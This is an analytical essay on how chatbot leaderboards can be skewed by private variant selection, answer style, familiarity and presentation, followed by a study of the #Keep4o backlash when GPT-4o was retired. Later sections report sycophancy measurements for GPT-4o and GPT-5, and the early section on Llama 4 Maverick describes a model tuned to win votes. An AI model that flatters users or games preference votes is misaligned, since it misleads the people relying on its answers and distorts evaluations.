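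Singh and colleagues suggest that new models may also score well because a developer can enter many variants of an unreleased model under codenames, then publish only the one with the highest score. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the period before Llama 4's release in 2025, and 10 from Google between January and March that year. They argue that this practice inflates scores and that only a few companies knew they could use it. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

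Choosing the highest score raises it in two ways. The developer may find a variant that really is better, or one that was merely lucky in its votes. If all the variants are equally good, the expected gain from luck is

gain = standard error of one score × expected maximum of N random draws

Suppose each variant has 3,000 votes against similar opponents, and 36% of them are ties or rejections that count as ties. The standard error of each rating is then about 5 Elo points. The expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, where N is the number of variants, is 0.56 for two variants, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. Luck would therefore add about 3, 10 and 11 points, respectively, to the highest rating.

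LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* also estimates that a developer would gain around 11 Elo points after testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes. The company got this figure by simulating identical models, starting from real Arena data.

Singh and colleagues give much higher estimates. They simulated variants of differing strength and found a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 of them, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note accompanying its reply, Arena objects that the result depends entirely on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. It also argues that finding a truly better variant isn't a distortion, since helping developers choose their best model is part of a leaderboard's purpose.

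In a small experiment on the real site, Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. As LMArena points out, a 17-point difference is unremarkable when each score has a margin of error of about 21 points. But it shows that when votes are few, chance alone can place identical models several ranks apart. With scores that uncertain, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 21 points above its true strength.

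They then entered two different variants of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. That gap is harder to attribute to chance, so part of it probably reflects voters' preferences. A developer who could test only one of the two might well have released the weaker one.

A lucky score and a launch bonus can look alike on a leaderboard because both start high and then decline. Luck inflates only the votes that led the developer to choose the variant, so later votes are unbiased and dilute the excess. If a model starts with 11 undeserved points from 3,000 private votes, 3,000 new votes halve the excess, and 9,000 new votes reduce it to less than 3 points. A launch bonus inflates the votes cast after release, and this bias fades only as people get used to the model.

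Researchers could separate the two explanations by discarding all votes cast before the release. If a frozen model's win rate still declined, a lucky choice could not be the cause.

In its reply, LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived. This should work well against luck but would do little about novelty, because a popular model can collect 2,000 votes in days. Claude 3 Opus averaged about 1,000 battles a day in 2024, so it would have passed that mark in roughly two days.

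Private testing could also make a launch bonus larger. Suppose a developer tests several variants that people would like equally well after a month of use, but one has an unusual style that adds 50 points to its rating when voters first see it. The private votes would favor that variant, and the developer would release it. The first public votes would not correct the choice, because the style would be as new to those voters as it was to the private testers.

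## Whether blind leaderboard votes favor familiar styles

Blind voting hides a chatbot's name, but voters still see how long its answers are, how they are formatted and how cheerful they sound. Several of these features correlate with winning, but it is harder to tell whether voters like them because they are familiar, since that depends on what each voter has read before.

### How style control works

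LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which ranks models with length and formatting held equal, by adding four terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = (a − b) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

As before, a and b are the strengths of the two models. Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature: length in tokens, headers, bold text or lists. Each γ is the weight that voters appear to give that feature. The strengths and weights are estimated together from the votes.

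The differences are proportional:

z = (feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

Dividing the difference in length by the combined length gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens and 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. LMSYS then rescales each normalized difference, z, so that the weights are comparable.

The method can separate a model's strength from the length of its responses because each model's responses vary in length. If models tend to do better in battles where they write more than usual, the weight for length goes up.

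Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249, while lists, headers and bold text had weights between 0.019 and 0.031. If one unit of length is one standard deviation, the usual scaling, an answer one unit longer beats an equally good one 56% of the time, an advantage of 43 Elo points. If a model wins 60% of its votes against a rival while writing answers one unit longer, adjusting for length would shrink its lead from 70 Elo points to about 27.

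With all four controls, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

### Why a popular style need not be a familiar one

A positive weight for length shows only that longer answers win more often. LMSYS warns that length may correlate with quality, for example when working through a problem step by step makes an answer both longer and more accurate.

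LMSYS estimated a weight of 0.111 for lists when it controlled only for formatting, but 0.031 when it also controlled for length. Most of the apparent preference for lists was therefore a preference for the longer answers that contain them. Some of the preference for length may likewise reflect a preference for better content.

Even a pure taste for long answers would not have to come from habit. The possible reasons predict different patterns:

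| Why voters choose a style | What the votes should show |
|---|---|
| It helps the reader | A larger advantage when a prompt needs explanation, and little when the extra text is padding |
| Nearly everyone likes how it looks | The same advantage among all voters |
| It is familiar | A larger advantage among voters who have read a lot of it |

Style control estimates one weight per feature for all voters together, so it can't distinguish between these patterns. It can also miss a familiarity bias. Suppose half the voters are used to a chatbot that writes lists, and this habit adds 0.3 to the log-odds that they choose an answer with a list. The other half are used to one that writes plain paragraphs, and for them a list subtracts 0.3. The estimated weight for lists would be about zero, even though habit influenced both groups' votes.

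If 80% of voters had the list habit, the average weight would be about 0.18, worth 31 Elo points. Style control would then remove most of the bias from the ranking, but the habit would be indistinguishable from a general taste for lists. Style control would also remove credit for any real benefit that lists give readers.

A house style includes more than four countable features. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emojis and emotional tone to Arena's controls in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. They used a language model to sort answers into five levels of tone, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of battles. But in a statistical model that considered all the factors together, the weights for tone were no larger than 0.043 in either direction, compared with 0.238 for length and close to zero for emojis. Cheerful answers may therefore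 win partly because they are longer or come from stronger models.

### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's release of its Llama 4 models in April 2025 shows how far a developer can move a model's rank by tuning it for votes. Meta advertised that "an experimental chat version" of one of the models, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena. That version ranked second, but it was not the one people could download.

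LMArena responded in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of that version's battles, promised to add the downloadable version to the site and said it was updating its policies.

According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version of Llama 4 gave consistently longer and more formatted answers and often used emoticons. By April 12, the released version ranked 32nd.

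According to The Decoder, neighboring models often have very similar scores, so a drop of 30 places may reflect only a small difference in score. The two Mavericks were also different models, so part of the gap may come from the substance of their answers rather than their style.

Style control moved the experimental version only from second place to fifth, so the length and formatting of its answers explain a small part of its lead over the released version, if Arena's average weights apply to those answers. Controlling for tone and emojis as well lowered its rank, so its enthusiasm probably helped too. The rest of the lead could come from wording, humor, better content or anything else the controls leave out.

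The episode is good evidence that tuning for votes works, but it doesn't show whether the style won because it was familiar or because it was new. Chatbots had been getting more expressive, which would make an enthusiastic answer familiar. But Maverick's version was extreme enough to attract attention, so some voters may have liked it because it was new.

### Comparing an answer with the current chatbot's

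Scale AI's SEAL Showdown leaderboard comes closer to measuring familiarity because one of the two answers in each comparison always comes from the chatbot the voter is already using. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an app in which registered users chat with any of several models and can switch between them at any time. The app occasionally invites users to compare two answers to their latest message.

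One answer comes from the current model, which Scale AI calls the in-flow model, and the other from an opponent the app selects. Users can decline before they see either answer. The app hides which model wrote which answer until users vote. It then continues the conversation from the winning answer and encourages them to switch to the winning model.

Scale AI includes an indicator for the in-flow model in its version of the Bradley–Terry model. One way to write this is

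log-odds that A beats B = (a − b) + c + κ(IA − IB) + style terms

Here c is a constant that can account for a general preference for one side of the screen. IA is 1 if A is the in-flow model and 0 otherwise, and IB is defined the same way for B. A positive κ means a model does better when the user has been talking to it. If κ were 0.2, the in-flow model would win 55% of decisive votes against an equally good opponent.

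Scale AI did not publish κ in its technical report or in a later post about GPT-5. It also says it will not share the votes behind the rankings, so outsiders cannot estimate κ.

Including the indicator still matters for the ranking. Suppose a popular model is the current one in 80% of its comparisons and the opponent in the other 20%. If the analysis left the indicator out, a κ of 0.2 would add an average of 0.12 to the model's log-odds, or 21 Elo points, because of its popularity. GPT-4.1 was by far the most used model in the app, although Scale AI chose opponents in a way that spread comparisons across models more evenly than usage.

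A published κ would be close to a direct test of familiarity, but users often choose their current model because they already prefer its answers. Encouraging users to switch to winning models strengthens this selection effect.

The current model also has an advantage within the conversation because it is continuing its own earlier answers, while the opponent has to continue another model's. An opponent that uses different terms or repeats an explanation could lose for that reason alone. But a user who is getting bored or frustrated with the current model may welcome a change, which would lower κ.

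Scale AI could separate these effects by assigning the first model at random in some conversations and estimating κ after users have read different amounts. An advantage that comes from continuing a conversation should disappear when the user starts a new one, while familiarity with a style should carry over.

Scale AI's follow-up post, *SEAL Showdown*, tested whether the setting explained why GPT-5, the reasoning version of the model, ranked surprisingly far below GPT-5 Chat, the version in ChatGPT. Scale AI asked annotators to write prompts for comparing GPT-5 with other models, outside any ongoing conversation. GPT-5 still lost most of its decisive comparisons against 11 of 12 opponents. Loyalty to a current chatbot is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for GPT-5's low rank, though the test provides little evidence about the size of κ for other models.

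### Length and waiting on Showdown

Showdown's users also tend to choose longer answers. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival wins 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer wins 67%. If an answer's side of the screen doesn't affect the vote, the remaining 13% are ties. The longer answer then wins 77% of the votes that aren't ties, equivalent to a lead of 210 Elo points.

That figure includes more than the effect of length. A difference of 2,000 tokens is roughly 1,500 words, so the shorter answer may have left out much of what the user asked for. The comparison also mixes models of different strength. When Scale AI controlled for length, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth, and GPT-5 Chat moved from second to first.

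Formatting also affected rankings. OpenAI's o3 often answered in plain text, and it rose from ninth place to fifth once Scale AI controlled for formatting. Readers may prefer formatted answers because they are used to them or because such answers are easier to scan.

Scale AI has a commercial interest in this market. Bloomberg Law's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) describes it as a data-labeling startup, meaning it sells training and evaluation data to AI developers. The leaderboard's voters are unpaid but get free access to expensive models. None of this means the results are wrong, but outsiders can't check them because the data are closed.

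Users also tended to choose answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may subconsciously take a delay as a sign of careful thought, though it acknowledges that there could be another explanation. Slower models may write better answers.

### The same text shown in two ways

An accidental experiment on compar:IA, a French government site for blind public votes on chatbots, separated the text of an answer from its appearance on screen. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026, *compar:IA*) built the site mainly to collect preferences in French.

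From March 2026, the site sometimes saved money by reusing an answer when a model had recently received the same opening prompt. It chose at random whether to show the visitor the stored answer or a new one. New answers appeared gradually as the model wrote them. Stored answers were supposed to appear gradually too, but a software fault cut the pauses short. Half of the stored answers finished within 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for new answers.

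Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found in *Worth the Wait?* that stored answers won 22% of 474 decisive votes against new ones. Showing an answer at once lowered its chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points, after adjusting for the prompt and the pair of models.

Differences in wording can't explain the advantage of answers that appear gradually. For 265 answers, the site had decisive votes on the same text shown both gradually and all at once. These answers won 57% of those votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared all at once, a difference of about 200 Elo points.

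Voters could give reasons for their votes, and they faulted the content of instant answers. They were 21 points less likely to call an instant answer complete, 13 points more likely to call it superficial and 8 points more likely to call it incorrect. The pattern was similar when the researchers compared identical texts. This is strong evidence that people can sincerely cite content as the reason for a choice that presentation influenced.

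A penalty for showing answers instantly could easily be mistaken for a dislike of one model's style. Suppose a site showed 10% of a model's answers instantly and all of its rivals' answers gradually. The model's win rate would fall by about 2.6 percentage points, lowering its rating by 18 Elo points. Controlling for length and formatting wouldn't remove the effect, because the text would be unchanged. The loss might look like a dislike of the model's long answers, since the estimated penalty was 48 points for long answers and 19 for short ones, though the difference between these estimates is uncertain.

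Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. People may give an answer credit for the work they seem to see, or they may find text easier to follow when it appears at a readable pace. Familiarity is another possibility, since nearly all chatbots write their answers out gradually and a full page that appears at once may look like a stock reply. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

Its prompts were also unusual. The ten most common accounted for 62% of the answers that the site could have replayed, and many were short questions, such as what the capital of France is. So the penalty may differ for original requests.

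The same researchers tested waiting time separately, using days when a provider's servers were busy. Among answers that appeared gradually, those delayed by congestion did not win detectably more often. The 95% interval for the effect of doubling the wait ran from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4. This counts against Scale AI's guess that people reward a delay, at least when the delay comes from busy servers instead of longer reasoning by the model.

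### Differences between users

Familiarity bias should make people with different histories prefer different models. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) looked for such differences among 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted at least 25 times in a 2023 dataset. They ranked the models separately for each user and compared each personal ranking with the overall one.

Gârbacea and colleagues found that the correlation between personal and overall rankings depended heavily on how they calculated the rankings. It averaged 0.43 with the running Elo system but 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model, which would mean that the leaderboard is almost no help in predicting what an individual likes. They conclude that users have stable and substantial differences in preference.

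Much of the disagreement could be noise. The users submitted an average of 59 different prompts each, across 20 models, so each model appeared about six times per user. A rating based on six votes has a standard error of roughly 140 Elo points. If the models' true ratings had a standard deviation of 100 points, personal rankings would correlate with the true ranking at only about 0.6 even if everyone had identical tastes. The observed correlation was 0.43, which is lower, but not by enough to show that people's tastes differ greatly.

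The near-zero Bradley–Terry result is harder to trust. Both methods used the same votes, and the Elo calculation started every model at the same rating for every user, so its agreement could not have come from the overall leaderboard. The Bradley–Terry figure is more likely low because the estimates become extreme when a model has had only a few battles and has won or lost them all.

Gârbacea and colleagues also predicted users' personal rankings from the topics and writing style of their prompts. These predictions had less error than the average ranking did, by 35% for Elo scores and 12% for Bradley–Terry scores. This suggests that some differences between users' rankings are real, but the test covered only 18 users, and the researchers had used the same 18 to choose the design of their prediction models.

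A better check of stability would be to split each user's votes in half and compute a ranking from each half. If a user's two rankings resembled each other more than they resembled other people's, the differences between users would be more than noise.

Larger groups of voters reduce this problem. In Scale AI's launch results for Showdown, ChatGPT led among users aged 30 to 50, while Gemini tied for the lead among those over 50 and did better with people who didn't write in English. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, used more than 100,000 comparisons from the same site and found that profession strongly affects which models people prefer, even apart from the topic of their questions.

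A familiarity bias could explain these patterns, but so could other causes. Lawyers may prefer a model because their firm has used it for a year, or because it drafts contracts better. Age and language also affect both what people need from a chatbot and which ones they have tried. A stable difference between users' preferences is evidence of a familiarity bias only if it corresponds to differences in what they have been reading.

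### Votes between similar models

Familiarity might also help explain why votes between related models are unusually one-sided. Bakshi and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, compared with the 60.3% implied by the two models' results against other opponents. The log-odds of a win were 1.37 times the Bradley–Terry prediction for two versions of one model, 1.26 times for different sizes of one model, and 1.12 times for other models from the same developer.

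The researchers compare this to choosing between two recordings of the same piece of music. The listener's taste in music hardly matters, so the choice depends on the few details that differ. Taste matters more when the pieces are different.

In votes from 2025, similar wording predicted one-sided results so well that knowing whether two models were related added very little. In votes from 2024, similar formatting was a better predictor than similar wording, and knowing whether the models were related still helped. In both years, similarity of meaning predicted less than surface similarity.

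Familiarity could produce this pattern. Two versions of one model usually share a style, so familiarity favors neither and voters choose based on quality. When the styles differ, some voters prefer one because they are used to it and others prefer the other for the same reason, which brings the overall result closer to 50%.

For example, suppose model A is better than model B by 0.4 log-odds. If they share a style, A wins 59.9% of the votes. If their styles differ, half the voters might favor A's style by 1.0 log-odds and half might favor B's by the same amount. A then wins 80.2% of the votes in one group and 35.4% in the other, or 57.8% overall. A's overall lead falls from 0.4 log-odds to about 0.32, so its lead is about 1.27 times as large when the models share a style.

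That is close to the figure for different sizes of one model, but it requires very strong tastes, with each group choosing its preferred style 73% of the time when two answers are equally good. Those tastes also need not come from habit, since votes from people who have always preferred brief answers would have the same effect. Bakshi and colleagues say that Arena's data can't separate differences between voters from the effect of comparing similar answers.

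Correcting for the effect hardly changes the leaderboard. In the larger dataset, models moved by an average of 2.2 Elo points, and none moved by more than 8, because about 89% of votes were between unrelated models. These small shifts don't rule out a familiarity bias in the ranking. If most voters favored the same familiar style, models that used it would score higher against all others, and this analysis would not remove that advantage.

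### Splitting votes by daily chatbot

The most useful missing analysis would split blind votes by the chatbot each voter uses every day. Style control could include this with one more term:

log-odds that A beats B = (a − b) + style terms + h(UA − UB)

UA is 1 if the voter uses A every day and 0 otherwise, and UB is the same for B. If h is positive, people tend to vote for their usual chatbot, and the log-odds of choosing A are 2h higher for A's daily users than for B's. If A writes better answers, both groups should choose it more often, but the log-odds gap between them should stay the same.

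If h is 0.1 and the two models are equally good, A would win 52.5% of votes from its own users and 47.5% from B's users. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 1,600 decisive votes from each group, which a large leaderboard could collect for a popular pair of models.

The result would still need careful interpretation, because people choose their daily chatbot and may pick one whose style they already like. Workers whose employer provides a particular chatbot would make a better sample, since most of them did not choose it. Researchers could compare people in similar jobs at companies with different suppliers, using the same prompts, or follow people whose employer changes supplier. If the new chatbot's style gained votes over the following months while its model did not change, familiarity would be a more convincing explanation than an existing taste for that style.

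Voters might also favor their usual chatbot out of loyalty, since answers can reveal which model wrote them. A site could ask voters to guess the models after they vote but before it shows the names. If h stayed positive among people who guessed wrong or couldn't guess, loyalty would be a less likely explanation.

A third model could help separate a preference for familiar style from loyalty to the model itself. If model A's users like its familiar layout, they should also favor an unrelated model with a similar layout. If they favor only A, they may recognize it, or it may suit their needs for reasons unrelated to layout.

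The public data from Arena and from compar:IA, which requires no account, don't show which chatbot each voter uses daily. Scale AI is better placed because its users have accounts and talk to named models in the same app where they vote. It could publish the in-flow coefficient, broken down by how many answers from that model each user had already read, without releasing individual votes.

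## How users respond when a familiar model is replaced

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for more than a year, and many users demanded it back. Unlike voters in blind comparisons, these users knew which model they were defending, so their protest could reflect GPT-4o's name and their history with it as well as the quality of its answers.

### From default model to retirement

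GPT-4o came out on May 13, 2024, and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). GPT-5 replaced it on August 7, 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe GPT-5 as the new default for all logged-in users and as a system that switches between models automatically. Willison (2025) noted that accounts lost the older models as soon as they received GPT-5.

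The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By August 12, he had pledged "plenty of notice" before any future removal, and the model was in the menu for all paying users, though free users did not get it back.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. The company said some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth. It said it had since tried to build those qualities into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Business customers could use GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3.

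If the 0.1% is a share of all users, it understates GPT-4o's popularity among the paying users who could choose it. For example, if one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users.

### What protesters wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), the most detailed study of the first protest, covers 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #Keep4o between August 6 and 14, 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained. About 13% of posts showed practical dependence on GPT-4o, 27% showed emotional attachment, and 6.3% showed both. Most posts (59%) fitted none of the themes.

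The figure for practical dependence is easy to misread because the codebook's definition includes feeling validated and understood, and only 3.7% of posts were about productivity or automation. The 27% figure for attachment may be too low, because a third of posts treated GPT-4o as more than a tool, which the codebook lists under relationships.

These are shares of posts, not people. The posts came from 381 accounts. The ten most active wrote 416 posts, slightly more than the 402 that Lai counted as showing attachment.

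Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from August 8 and 9, nearly all of them from X. Attachment was the main theme in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to culture, with Japanese users more inclined to describe a lost relationship and English speakers more inclined to protest or joke. But the coding rules may have widened the gap, because they assigned ambiguous posts to the more emotional category, and posts with an ambiguous emotional tone were more common in Japanese.

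Yiwen Wu's much larger study, from August 2026, covers 61,846 original #Keep4o posts in 38 languages, written by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. The language model GPT-4o mini sorted the posts. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its responses, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count toward two reasons.

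These percentages are provisional. So far, Yiwen Wu has checked only the coding of reasons, on 200 posts. For the main reasons, agreement between one human coder and the majority of five language models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement.

None of the three studies can show how ordinary users felt, because people who preferred GPT-5 or didn't notice the change had no reason to post under #Keep4o. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, so even the largest study includes about one account for every 110,000 weekly users.

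### Habit, attachment and loss of choice

There are at least four plausible reasons for the protest, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | Would people prefer GPT-4o in a blind test? | What should end the complaints? |
|---|---|---|
| Habit and learned prompting | Its regular users might, because they know its style | Several weeks with the new model |
| Attachment to GPT-4o | Only if they recognize it | Getting GPT-4o back, or time |
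| Loss of choice | No | Getting the choice back |
| GPT-5 behaves differently | Yes, if they like the old behavior better, even if they never used GPT-4o | A change to the new model |

Habit is the least common of these in the posts. Some users described learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their work around its output, but Naito classified only 8 of 150 posts as mainly about habits or effects on daily life. In Yiwen Wu's data, 11% of the posts that gave a reason cited personalized support or a shared working history.

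Posts probably understate habit, though, since a user who finds GPT-5's unfamiliar layout harder to skim may simply write that GPT-5 is worse.

Attachment was the largest theme in Naito's sample and the most common reason in Yiwen Wu's. Users of models from companies other than OpenAI also become attached. Platformer reports that about 200 people attended a mock funeral in San Francisco for Anthropic's Claude 3 models in August 2025. Anthropic had announced the models' retirement about two months before shutting them off, so sudden removal can't explain that reaction.

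Lai tested the role of lost choice by searching posts for particular phrases. Demands about users' rights appeared in 27.7% of posts that mentioned losing a choice and 14.9% of the others. They appeared in 51.6% of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced". Emotional language about the loss was not significantly more common in posts that mentioned losing a choice. Lai concludes that taking away the choice helped turn private grievances into a collective protest.

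This conclusion is reasonable but explains little about why people preferred GPT-4o. Someone who writes that OpenAI forced a change on them is already complaining about their rights, so the two kinds of language should often appear together. Getting the choice back also didn't end the dispute. #Keep4o posts continued after August and peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026, which OpenAI had announced two weeks in advance.

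### Whether the newer models were colder

OpenAI deliberately made GPT-5 less effusive and cut sycophantic responses from 14.5% to under 6%, according to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o*. Users who complained of a new personality were therefore right that the model's behavior had changed. Many went further and said the newer models had lost their empathy.

Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested that claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. They wrote 14 emotionally difficult conversations, each with ten user messages, and ran every conversation five times with each of GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. An AI judge then scored all 2,100 replies using criteria that a clinical psychologist designed.

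| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Safety of advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy could be due to chance, and empathy is unlikely to have dropped by more than about 0.1 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini. The other two differences are statistically clear. In one conversation where a 17-year-old discloses self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognizing the crisis averaged 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini was more willing to give advice that, under the psychologist's criteria, only professionals should give.

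The study doesn't refute the protesters, partly because it tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than the one that replaced GPT-4o for most conversations. The researchers also told every model to "be warm", which could hide a difference in how warm the models are without that instruction. A product of the first author's company rated the replies instead of people, and nobody has yet validated it against human experts.

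Keeman and Keeman suggest that users felt a loss because GPT-4o was less consistent, so it sometimes produced unusually moving replies that people remembered. The scores offer little support for this. GPT-4o's empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's. Its scores for recognizing a crisis varied much more, but they averaged 8.41 out of 10, so most of that variation must come from failures.

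*Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) also found no loss of empathy when it compared models acting as supporters in simulated conversations. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.27 for empathic communication, compared with 8.57 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o gave more advice and did less to draw people out or express understanding.

Both studies define empathy by what a reply does, such as acknowledging a feeling. A reply can do this correctly and still sound impersonal, so users who called GPT-5 cold may have meant its tone, its shorter answers or its lack of emojis.

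### Blind comparisons of GPT-4o and GPT-5

Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, ran the best blind comparison with a reported sample. It paid 490 people to hold 850 personal conversations, such as venting or asking for sensitive advice. Each message went to both GPT-4o and GPT-5, and neither the evaluators nor the people running the test knew which model was which. Evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and the other 9% were ties.

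Excluding ties, GPT-4o won 52.7% of the comparisons, a lead of 19 Elo points. This lead could easily be due to chance, although Surge AI calls it a clear preference. The 95% interval runs from about 5 points behind to 44 points ahead, and two equally popular models would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight.

In more specific ratings, the evaluators flagged GPT-4o for sycophancy in 9% of cases and GPT-5 in 2%. They said both models sounded robotic more than half the time, GPT-5 more often than GPT-4o. This supports the protesters' description of GPT-5 as stiffer, although the evaluators as a group barely preferred one model to the other.

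Smaller comparisons are just as close. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts rated answers to 50 online requests for advice. They scored GPT-4o slightly higher than GPT-5 on nearly every quality, but ranked the two about equally overall. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared 20 pairs of texts by the two models. The group leaned toward GPT-5, but individuals differed widely, and one who preferred GPT-4o overall also found it more authentic. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who didn't know the models' names chose to keep GPT-5.2 slightly more often than GPT-4o.

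These results suggest that readers in blind comparisons have no strong preference between GPT-4o and its successors. But an average near 50% could hide a minority who strongly prefer GPT-4o, and the protesters may belong to that minority. Surge AI could look for such a minority by having the same evaluators judge many more conversations, since 850 conversations are fewer than two per evaluator.

The behavior people saw in ChatGPT may also have differed from what researchers tested, because Surge AI and Keeman and Keeman reached the models through an API, which lets software use a model directly. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found that sycophancy can differ greatly between a model's app and its API. On one measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 38% in its app and 22% through the API, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 43% and 89%.

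In ChatGPT, GPT-5 could answer with a fast chat model or a slower reasoning model, so two people complaining about GPT-5 may have been reading answers from different models. Scale AI found that voters liked the reasoning model less the longer it was set to think.

### Named and blind choices

Suppose people choose GPT-4o 60% of the time when they can see the models' names, but only 45% of the time when the same answers appear without names. Since the answers are identical, the names must cause the reversal, perhaps through attachment, loyalty to a familiar product or resentment of its replacement. In this example, showing the names would add about 105 Elo points to GPT-4o's rating.

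If a preference for GPT-4o reversed in a blind test, that would be evidence of familiarity with the product, not with its writing style, because readers can still see the style when the model's name is hidden. To measure the effect of familiarity with the style, researchers would have to split blind votes by how much each person had used GPT-4o.

In August 2025, while protesters were demanding GPT-4o, an anonymous developer published a website for comparing it blind with GPT-5. Visitors voted in 5, 10 or 20 rounds and then learned which model they had chosen more often. According to VentureBeat, a slight majority of those who posted their results had preferred GPT-5. Some people took this as a reversal of the preference the protesters had expressed.

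The posted results don't show that anyone's preference reversed, since the people who posted them were not necessarily the people who had protested. Visitors also chose whether to post. If visitors' results were evenly split between the two models, but 12% of those who got GPT-5 posted and only 10% of those who got GPT-4o did, about 55% of the posted results would favor GPT-5.

Individual results are unreliable too, because a visitor who picks at random for five rounds will choose the same model at least four times 37.5% of the time. The developer had also told both models to give short answers without formatting, because otherwise it was too easy to tell them apart. This removed much of the style that people said they missed.

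The test needs the same people to judge the same answers with and without model names, in random order. Surge AI's design would need only a second round with the names visible.

### Whether the complaints faded

The backlash resembles a primacy effect. If it was one, people who kept using GPT-5 should have grown happier with it, even if OpenAI had not changed the model.

But complaints could have declined because of OpenAI's repairs, even if users had not got used to the new model. On launch day, the system that chose between models broke, and Altman said this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", as Willison recorded. Within a week, OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for paying users and was working on a warmer personality for GPT-5, according to TechRadar's *GPT-4o and older LLMs restored for paid ChatGPT users*.

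By January 2026, most use had moved to GPT-5.2. The shift fits a primacy effect but also status quo bias, since newer models were the default and choosing GPT-4o took an extra step. From September 2025, ChatGPT could also switch to another model during emotional conversations, even if the user had selected GPT-4o, which may have made GPT-4o less appealing to the people most attached to it.

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) measured how the concepts raised in Reddit posts about a chatbot changed after a new release. For GPT-5, the changes in roughly the first nine days were similar to those over the full period of about 45 days, with a correlation of 0.78. This suggests that the early complaints didn't give way to entirely different ones. The evidence is limited, though, because the longer period includes the first nine days and the correlation compares the mix of concepts,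 not how common complaints were.

The #Keep4o posts also can't show whether users got used to GPT-5. The number of posts rose whenever OpenAI did something to GPT-4o, so it reflects news more than daily experience with GPT-5. The paying users who missed GPT-4o most could also return to it, so they had little need to adapt. If the unhappiest users left ChatGPT, complaints would fall even if nobody had changed their mind.

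GPT-5's habit of offering further help may have become less appealing as users saw it repeatedly. Surge AI's evaluators liked the offers, which made the model seem like a better listener, but they noticed that the offers followed a formula. In March 2026, OpenAI updated a later model, GPT-5.3 Instant, to use fewer phrases such as "If you want…". OpenAI doesn't say that repetition was the problem, so this is only a possible example of a fading novelty effect.

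### Complaints about later replacements

If people simply dislike losing a model they know, each replacement should provoke a similar response. GPT-5.1 is a useful comparison with GPT-4o because OpenAI designed it partly to satisfy people who missed the older model. GPT-5.1 came after GPT-5, and OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, just over seven months after GPT-5 launched. Users therefore had much less time with it than with GPT-4o, which had been available for about 21 months.

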